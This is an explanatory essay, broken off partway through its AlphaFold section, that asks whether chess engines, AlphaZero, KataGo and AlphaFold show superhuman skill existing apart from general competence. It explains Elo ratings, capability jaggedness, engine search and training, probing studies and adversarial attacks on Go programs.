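# What chess engines, AlphaFold and other specialist AI systems show about separating one skill from general competence

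## Skill, general competence and the argument from specialist systems

A specialist system is an AI system built and trained for one domain, with inputs and outputs that fit only that domain. Chess engines are the oldest well-known examples. Others include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the AI models that forecast weather. General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in and produce text, and a single model answers questions about law, cookery and programming.

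The best specialist systems far exceed people at their one task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no person can now beat the leading engines. Those engines can only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a board in view of its camera.

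Readers can easily conclude too much from this contrast. The possibility claim is that a system can be superhuman at one skill while lacking general competence. The transfer claim goes further and says that developers can give a general-purpose language model a similarly uneven set of abilities. Some proposals to build specialist AI instead of general AI start from the examples of chess engines and AlphaFold, so it matters which claim those examples support.

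### Measuring one skill

Chess federations measure playing strength on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the standard formula for the expected score of player A against player B:

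E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher than the opponent's, the exponent is −1, the denominator is 1.1, and A's expected score is 0.91, or about 91 points from 100 games. With a gap of 800 points, it rises to 99 points from 100 games. The formula does not separate wins from draws.

Only differences between ratings matter, and only among players whose results connect them. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) calls the scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations, and adding 500 to every rating in a pool would change no prediction. An engine rated 3,500 on a list of engines that mostly play one another is therefore not 700 points better than a person rated 2,800 on FIDE's list, because nothing ties the two lists together. Ratings can also shift within a single list. FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024, and the adjustment that Milvang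 describes moved a player rated 1,500 to 1,700 without any new games.

### Measuring many skills

An Elo rating measures one skill. A system's capability profile is how well it performs on each of many tasks, and its capability skew is how far its best skills exceed the rest. A chess engine's profile is about as skewed as possible.

Putting a number on this requires a common scale for unlike tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use human performance as the yardstick. Their word for unevenness is jaggedness. For each task they take the system's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation (roughly, how far people typically fall from that average). The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the system beats or trails people. They then clip extreme values, for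 instance at 3 and −3, so that one freak result does not swamp the calculation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z(i) − mean z)² )

where N is the number of tasks. An invented example has three tasks: chess, summarising a report, and arithmetic word problems. On each, people average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. A specialist scores 120, 0 and 0, and a generalist scores 65, 60 and 55.

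| System | z-scores before clipping | z-scores after clipping | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 7, −5, −5 | 3, −3, −3 | 2.83 |
| Generalist | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.41 |

The specialist's clipped scores average −1, so they lie 4, 2 and 2 away from their mean. The squares of those distances average 8, and J is the square root of that, 2.83. Without clipping, J would be 5.66, so clipping halves J for the kind of system whose skew is greatest. J can also be the same for a system that is unusually good at one task and a system that is unusually bad at one. A system with clipped scores of 3, 3 and −3, superb at two tasks and hopeless at one, also has a J of 2.83, so readers need the individual scores to see how a system is skewed.

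Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two of Google's language models and only two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above its human comparison group on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below on a set of visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above, for a J of 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests, and its scores were more even.

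### Where a machine's skill comes from

Deep Blue's skill came from its programmers, who wrote rules for searching through moves and judging positions. Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, representing a chess position or a sentence, for example, into another. It has very many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps to improve some quantity, called the training objective. Training does not directly strengthen an ability that does nothing to improve the objective.

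Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Because the collection covers nearly every subject, better prediction draws on grammar, geography, arithmetic and much else at once. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

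Reinforcement learning also works without any text. In self-play, a system generates its own data by playing against itself, so the supply of games never runs out and the opponent improves at the same pace. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument from specialist systems runs as follows.

1. Some system performs one task better than any person.
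2. That system lacks competence at nearly everything else.
3. Therefore superhuman skill at one task can exist without general competence. (This is the possibility claim.)
4. General-purpose language models are like that system in the respects that allowed the skill to exist alone.
5. Therefore developers can give a general-purpose language model a similarly uneven capability profile. (This is the transfer claim.)

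Deep Blue is enough to show that a machine can be superhuman at one skill without general competence. More chess engines add nothing to that proof, but examples from other fields can show that the same is true of other skills. A chess engine is no evidence that a machine could be superhuman at running a company while knowing little else.

The transfer claim depends on step 4, which rests on premises about architecture, data and training objective that chess engines do not establish. Their architecture, for example, differs from a language model's. A chess engine can output only moves, so its designers ruled out competence at cookery before training began. A language model outputs text, which can express a recipe, a proof or a chess move, so any incompetence has to come from its training or from later edits to the network.

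The training data differ as well. Games from self-play contain no information about biology. For a language model, developers would need text that teaches the wanted skill and little else, or a way to remove the other abilities afterwards. That may be feasible for some skills and hopeless for others, because a programming textbook also teaches English, some logic and a fair amount of arithmetic. The objectives differ too. Training to win at chess rewards only chess ability, whereas training to predict text rewards any ability that helps with any of the text. A developer can follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on one narrow task, but by then the network already has many other abilities.

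If one of these premises fails, the chess engine would no longer be evidence for the transfer claim. The claim could still be true, but it would need evidence from language models.

### Buying skill without generality

In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess drew on the whole range of rational thought, so a machine that played it well would have to plan, learn and reason much as people do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces this mistake to applying to machines an inference that works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using general abilities that would serve for many other things. The person's skill is therefore good evidence of those abilities. The inference fails for machines because they can reach the same standard without those abilities.

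Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines skill as performance at a given task, and intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill. He assesses this efficiency over a range of tasks, allowing for how much they differ from what the system has met before. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither they nor their designers knew in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

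Designers can therefore give a system skill at a known task by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by using training data. Chollet uses a lookup table to show how little generality a system needs when it relies on data. The table stores situations with good responses, and it handles a new situation by returning the response to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, was a loosely similar real case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it handled only a restricted version of the game with 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

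Chollet's formal framework makes the same distinction. An "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", and only the skill program runs at test time. A finished chess engine is a skill program, and the intelligence lay in whatever produced it, which for Deep Blue was its engineers.

This account explains why the possibility claim is true, but it gives no reason to be more confident of the transfer claim. These systems gained skill without generality because their knowledge or data concerned one task, whereas pretraining on text covers thousands. In 2019 Chollet judged that the neural networks of the time generalised only to new cases of a task they had already practised, and he proposed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test for broader generalisation. That judgement no longer describes the best language models. A later version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, measures whether a system can explore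 unfamiliar environments and solve problems in them efficiently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent and beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels. When a model does well at a new task because it learns new tasks readily, its skill and its general competence may have the same source, and it is less obvious how to keep one and discard the other.

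### Savant and strange systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the idea, suggested by talk of narrow and general systems, that AI moves along a single line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. In *The Global Brain Argument*, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel report it, Schneider describes "savant" systems, which exceed people at some things and fall well short of them at others, using chatbots rather than chess engines as examples. Schneider thinks chatbots already have a kind of general intelligence, because they work across many topics, and expects them to pass people in some respects without ever matching the ordinary human pattern.

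Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence" to "savant", noting that many autistic people object to the latter. They also take Schneider's objection further. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argue that there is no principled way to list the goals and environments, weight them and add them up. Two equally sensible scoring schemes could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

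Their case shows that a general-purpose language model can have an uneven profile of abilities by human standards, but this falls short of the transfer claim. Developers did not intend chatbots to be bad at counting, and a model with scattered weak spots is still competent at many things, whereas a chess engine is competent at one. Their objection to a single scale is also conditional, since they write that collapsing many abilities into one number loses a great deal of information to the extent that the abilities correlate weakly.

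### The general capability factor

Among language models the correlations are strong, and this is the main reason to doubt the transfer claim. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics tends to be good at programming too. In a separate Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single weighted sum of models' scores, with every test weighted positively, captured about half of the variation across tests. This sum is the general capability factor. If skills usually appear together,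 producing one alone may be difficult.

Epoch AI turns this regularity into a running measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets one capability number C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average, which is a lot for a formula that gives each model a single number. The scale is arbitrary, as Elo's is. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and on that scale it puts the original GPT-4, from March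 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.

Developers' priorities do affect which skills a model is relatively good at. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the Epoch Capabilities Index using only tests from one field, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general level would suggest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's Claude models have long scored above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap can be small, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics scores were within one point of their general scores. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is less than a month of progress.

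These figures compare language models with each other, not with people, so they do not show weaknesses that all the models share. Epoch AI also cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which inflates some of the correlations. The data are also limited to the models that developers chose to build, most of which were meant to be good at everything. One exception is DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model released on the same day in November 2023 as Yi-34B, a general model of nearly the same size. Epoch AI gives the programming model a score of 96 and the general one 117. It warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field, so the 21-point gap is a sign of weaker general performance and does not measure how well DeepSeek Coder programmed.

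## Chess and Go engines

A chess engine takes in a position and returns a move, and can do nothing else, whereas even a programming model such as DeepSeek Coder takes in and produces ordinary text. Since the 1990s programmers have built engines using hand-written rules, self-play and, more recently, the type of network that language models use. Comparing these engines helps show which features make them narrow.

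### How an engine picks a move

An engine needs a search and an evaluation. The search works through moves, replies and further replies, and the evaluation scores each resulting position. Chess programmers usually measure this score in pawns, so +1 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn.

In an invented example, White can either develop a knight or take a pawn, and the engine looks one reply ahead.

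| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation for White |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the knight | Castle | +0.5 |
| Develop the knight | Attack the knight | +0.2 |
| Take the pawn with a bishop | Trap the bishop | −2.0 |
| Take the pawn with a bishop | Castle | +1.0 |

Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. That makes developing the knight worth +0.2 and taking the pawn worth −2.0, so the engine develops the knight. Programmers call this rule minimax.

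The engine could have skipped the last row. Once it has found the reply that traps the bishop, taking the pawn cannot be worth more than −2.0, and White already has a move worth +0.2. Alpha-beta search applies this reasoning throughout the tree. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) leads to 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. An alpha-beta search that always tries the best move first needs to evaluate only about 2 × 30³, or 54,000. No engine orders its moves that well, but good guesses about which move to try first still let an engine look much further ahead.

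### From Deep Blue to Stockfish

IBM's engineers wrote Deep Blue's evaluation by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the usual form of such an evaluation, taking a later engine, Stockfish 8, as their example:

v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as the number of knights, the state of the pawns or the safety of the king, and each w is that feature's weight. If a knight counts 3 and a pawn 1, a side that is a knight up and two pawns down starts at +1, and the other features adjust the total. Engines of this kind also had a book of opening moves and tables of solved endgames. Deep Blue combined its evaluation with special chips that examined more than 100 million positions a second, and beat Kasparov by 3½ points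 to 2½.

All of this was built-in knowledge about chess, so Deep Blue doesn't show how to remove abilities from a system that already has them.

Stockfish is a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008. In 2020 its programmers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, an idea they took from programs that play shogi (Japanese chess). The network's input records which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few of those entries, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again, which lets an ordinary processor run the network very quickly. Stockfish's developers said that version 12, the first with the network, would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. In 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation but kept alpha-beta search and many hand-written rules for guiding it.

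Switching to an evaluation learned from chess positions made Stockfish much stronger at chess but no better at anything else, so hand-written evaluation cannot be the reason chess engines are narrow.

### AlphaZero step by step

In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are far more possible moves than in chess, and programmers never managed to write a good method for evaluating positions by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead used neural networks trained partly on human games, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to nil. DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

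AlphaZero uses a single neural network with two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as

(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position. The first output, p, gives a probability to every move, and a high probability marks a move as worth examining. The second, v, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program then searches, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs a series of simulations, 800 for each move during training. A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its record for every move along the line. At each step the program chooses the move a with the highest value of

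Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well, while the second is larger for moves that have a high network probability and that the search has rarely tried.

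Suppose that c is 1 and a position has two moves. The search has tried move X 15 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a network probability of 0.7. It has tried move Y once, with a value of 0.05 and a probability of 0.3. N is 16, so its square root is 4. X scores 0.10 + 0.7 × 4/16, or 0.275, and Y scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 4/2, or 0.65, so the next simulation tries Y. If that simulation returns a value of −0.35, Y's average drops to −0.15 and its score to 0.26. X now scores 0.28, and the search goes back to it. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move that it has tried most often. (During training it picks moves in proportion to how often it has tried them, which makes the games more varied.)

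Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are close to random play. The program plays against itself and stores, for each position, the share of simulations that went to each move, π, and the final result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probability for each move matches the share of simulations the search gave that move. If the search divided its simulations 75 to 25 between two moves and the network had rated the moves equally, the term is 0.69. A perfect match would lower it to 0.56. The third term keeps the parameters small, and its constant c is unrelated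 to the one in the search.

The network can learn from the search because the search plays better than the network does alone. As the network learns to imitate the search, the search improves too, and the cycle repeats. Every term in the training objective that depends on the network's output concerns moves or results in one game, so training never rewards any other ability.

AlphaZero's chess network trained for nine hours on 44 million games, which were generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. It passed Stockfish 8 after four hours. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, scoring 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a gap of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network was far better at selecting which positions to examine. In a further 1,200 games from twelve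 common openings, AlphaZero won 290 and lost 24.

The terms of the match were open to dispute because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware and each had a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. In a later match of 1,000 games, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Stockfish's developers rated version 11, released about two years after the first match, 150 points above the version that lost it. The possibility claim does not depend on which program was better, because both were far stronger than any human player.

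### A general method and three narrow networks

DeepMind presented AlphaZero as a general algorithm, and it was general in that Silver and colleagues used the same learning method, search and network design for chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters each time.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
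| Input grids describing the position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent in the 100-game match | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The first two rows show how completely the chess and Go skills were separated. The chess network has 4,672 outputs, each representing a way to move a piece from a square on an 8-by-8 board, so it has no output for placing a stone on a Go board. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with a general architecture for learning games but not with transfer in the strict sense, because a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

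AlphaZero's training method was therefore general, but each network it produced was narrow. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure could acquire several skills, and it produced three separate skill programs. People who cite AlphaZero as evidence that AI is becoming general usually mean the method, while those who cite it as a safely limited system mean a finished network.

The method needs exact rules, so that the program can work out where each move leads, and a clear result at the end of every game. DeepMind supplied the rules by hand, along with the layout of the board and the way pieces move. Silver and colleagues did not try to train one network on all three games, so their results don't show whether a single network could have learned them together.

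### A chess transformer without search

AlphaZero's chess network differed from a language model in almost every respect, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. A later DeepMind experiment allows a closer comparison. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the network design behind language models, to play chess without any search. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of small units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for each token draw on the others.

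Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish computing time. Their largest network had 270 million parameters, tiny by the standards of current language models. It takes a 77-character description of the position followed by one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chance, from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

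The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is in the grandmaster range, but only 2299 against other programs on the site. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups also seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network receives only the current position, so when several moves all looked certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. To prevent this, the program played Stockfish's choice in such positions.

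Memorisation cannot explain the network's strength. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data. A lookup table like Chollet's would have done badly on these puzzles, because a single displaced pawn can turn a winning move into a losing one. The network had learned something that carries over to new positions, but only within chess.

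The experiment rules out several explanations for why chess engines are narrow. This network is narrow even though it plays at a high level without search and learned from labelled examples rather than self-play. It is also a transformer, so that design does not produce breadth by itself. The form of its training objective does not explain the narrowness either, because it is close to a language model's. Both networks learn to put high probability on the correct item in a list, which is a win-percentage band for the chess network and a fragment of text for the language model.

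Making the model larger did not broaden its abilities either. The training data contained only chess, so the extra capacity went into playing chess better. In a tournament between programs, the model's rating rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2299 with 270 million.

The remaining factors are the data, the inputs and the outputs. All three are narrow in this experiment, so it cannot show how much each contributes. A network that took in and produced ordinary text but trained only on records of chess games would isolate the effect of the data. The experiment is also not evidence for the transfer claim, because its network started with random parameters and never had broad abilities to lose. The result does support the possibility claim, because it shows that a developer can build a narrow system from the same kind of network as a general one.

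Search still adds a lot of strength. In the same tournament, AlphaZero scored 1777 when it played the move its network thought most probable, and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. The new network scored between the two, and all of them finished below the version of Stockfish that had supplied the labels, which scored 2711. Ruoss and colleagues see a safety advantage in learning from labels, because a network that copies an existing expert is unlikely to go far beyond it. Self-play doesn't have this limit, which is how AlphaZero overtook the engines of its day.

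### How strong engines are now

In early 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for the human world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Eight major versions have followed, and the developers measured the latest, Stockfish 19 (September 2026), at up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. Engines are now so far ahead of people that developers can test them only against other engines.

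The main test is the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish won its twelfth season in a row in 2026, beating the engine Reckless 59 points to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

Absolute ratings are less informative. One volunteer group rates Stockfish at about 3650 in ordinary chess. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), posted to a chess-programming forum, gives the group's ratings for Stockfish 18 in two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions as 4093 and 3829. The 264-point gap reflects the lists' separate scales rather than a difference in skill. These variants are also about as far from ordinary chess as Stockfish can go, and even for them programmers had to add support for the altered castling rules.

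Leela Chess Zero began in 2018 as an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero and is now the best-known engine that relies on a large neural network. Its developers have replaced the original design with a transformer. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer of 191 million parameters with an older Leela network of about the same size. The transformer added more than 100 Elo points when the engine also searched, whereas 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to version 17, had added about 46. Versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish to win a knockout cup and two other events in the same championship series, but they have not won its main title in recent years. In another forum post, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) lists Leela's scores in the finals of seasons 26 to 28 as 43, 41.5 and 42.5 out of 100.

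Leela's network gains much of its strength from a design that fits chess and little else. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The standard ways of encoding token positions in a transformer suit language, where nearby words are usually more closely related than distant ones. Distance is a poor guide in chess, because a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite one. Monroe and colleagues therefore added a component that uses the whole position to compute which squares affect each other. Using only its move probabilities, without search, their network scored 2374 in a test where the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2299, and it needed less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Monroe and colleagues note that the component is specialised to chess and that other fields would need their own designs.

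Engines can also learn from other engines. Stockfish's developers used a strong Leela network to rescore the hundreds of billions of positions on which they train Stockfish's much smaller network. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. The training transfers only judgements about chess positions. Engines have improved enormously in the almost thirty years since Deep Blue, but they have gained no competence outside chess.

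### What the networks represent

Playing this well might still require some general grasp of planning or cause and effect that the network has no way to express. Researchers can use a probe to look for such knowledge inside a network. They record the network's internal activity on many positions, then fit a simple formula to predict some property of the position from that activity. If the formula works on new positions, the activity contains information about the property.

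McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's chess network at many stages of its training. Many of the properties they tested, such as the balance of material and the safety of each king, came from Stockfish's old evaluation, which human experts had written by hand. DeepMind gave AlphaZero none of these ideas and trained it through self-play, yet probes could recover many of them, with greater accuracy as training went on. A probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which may not use it to choose moves.

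Studies of Leela have tested more directly whether the network uses the information it represents, by altering its internal activity and observing how its choice of move changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used this method and found that Leela's network, running without search, represents later moves in the best line of play and relies on them when choosing its next move. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns later with 92 per cent accuracy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override this look-ahead.

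Looking ahead is the best candidate for a general ability inside a chess network, because planning is useful almost everywhere. But the studies found it in a form tied to chess, with activity on particular squares representing particular moves. No one has shown that the same parameters could plan a delivery route. This would be hard to test because the network accepts only chess positions. Researchers would have to add new inputs and outputs and train them, and any success might come from that training.

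People can also learn from what the network knows. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that human games did not account for well. They kept the ideas that a weaker network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices and solved a new set. All four did better the second time. The study had no control group and each player attempted only a few dozen puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Either way, the knowledge they gained was about chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, trained a language model to draw on the internal activity of Leela. Here too, the network contributed chess knowledge, in the form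 of judgements about positions, while the language model supplied the ability to explain.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and it is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, known as an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

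The adversarial policy played Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily, but it beat KataGo with one trick. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversarial policy got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo continued to evaluate the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Giving KataGo more time to search made the trick less reliable but did not stop it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

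Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot describe three players who beat each other in a circle. The adversarial policy's score of 97 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 600 points above KataGo's. The amateurs who beat the policy would need an even higher rating, yet KataGo easily beats amateurs. KataGo's rating is a fair summary of its results against opponents who try to play good Go, the only kind it had met in self-play.

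KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own by training new adversarial policies against each. A new policy won 91 per cent of games against the version trained on attack positions. The second defence alternated, over several rounds, between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. A fresh attacker still won 81 per cent of games against the final version. The third defence was a Go program built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. That program lost 78 per cent of its games to a new attacker. The defences stopped some of the older attacks, but most of the reliable new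 ones were variations on the surrounded ring.

KataGo failed to apply a rule that beginners learn in their first lesson. A person who had lost a game this way would watch for rings in the next one, but KataGo's parameters stay fixed between games, so it can keep losing the same way indefinitely. Even retraining it on examples only partly fixed the problem. This suggests that KataGo had learned which shapes are usually safe, but not a fully general way to check whether a group can survive. Large rings under attack seldom appeared in the self-play games it trained on, so training did little to correct its mistakes with them.

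The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because no human champion has faced an opponent that practised for millions of games against a frozen copy of them. People might also have exploitable habits that such an opponent would find. KataGo also understands Go in the sense that matters for most purposes, since it finds good moves in positions that no one has played before.

The attacks on KataGo show that a specialist system can have a weakness within its own game, in addition to lacking abilities outside it as chess engines do. If a capability profile treated Go as one task, KataGo's score would be superhuman and the weakness would not appear. A developer who wants a specialist system because its abilities are well defined would therefore still have to look for gaps within the speciality.

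## AlphaFold and protein structure

A chess program can generate its own training games because the rules determine who won, whereas confirming a protein's shape requires measuring it in a laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes from a limited stock of measurements. It extends the claim that one skill can be separated from general competence beyond board games to a scientific problem, but it depended heavily on others' earlier work.

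### The task

Proteins are chains of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds. Biologists call each unit in the chain a residue. In a cell, the chain usually folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry oxygen in the blood. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, takes the amino acid sequence as a string of letters and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen.

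Nielsen (2023) notes in *How is AI impacting science?* that genome sequencing reveals a protein's amino acid sequence for a few cents at most, whereas working out its structure routinely takes months. By 2020 biologists had collected hundreds of millions of sequences but only about 170,000 structures, which they shared in the public Protein Data Bank.

The task suits a specialist system because the input and output always have the same form and the archive supplies worked examples. The field also had a reliable way to measure progress, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, then compare the predictions with laboratory measurements, so entrants cannot tune their programs to the answers or report only their successes.

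CASP's main score is roughly the percentage of residues that a program puts in the right place. Through the 2010s, the winner typically scored between 30 and 50. DeepMind won in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, which used a neural network to predict the distances between residues and then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. DeepMind replaced it with an entirely new design for the next contest, CASP14, in 2020.

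### Clues from related proteins

Researchers had tried for decades to simulate the physics of folding, but the calculations were too slow and too inaccurate for even moderate-sized proteins. AlphaFold 2 starts from evolutionary history instead. It searches databases for proteins with similar sequences, often versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment, with matching residues in the same column.

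An invented example shows why this helps. Four related proteins have electrically charged residues at three positions.

| Protein | Position 12 | Position 40 | Position 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| B | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| C | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| D | Negative | Negative | Positive |

In all four proteins, positions 12 and 87 have opposite charges, while position 40 varies independently. Opposite charges attract, so one explanation is that residues 12 and 87 touch in the folded protein. In that case, a mutation that changed one charge would weaken the fold until a second mutation changed the other. With only four proteins, the pattern could be a coincidence. Among 100 proteins, about 50 would have opposite charges at the two positions if each were positive half the time and they varied independently. If 95 did, coincidence would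 be a poor explanation.

Shared ancestry can produce similar patterns, because close relatives inherit many of the same residues whether or not those residues touch. During training, DeepMind hid or altered some entries in the alignment and had AlphaFold restore them, which rewarded the network for learning how positions vary together. DeepMind did not give it a formula for distinguishing patterns caused by contact from those caused by ancestry.

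### Turning clues into a shape

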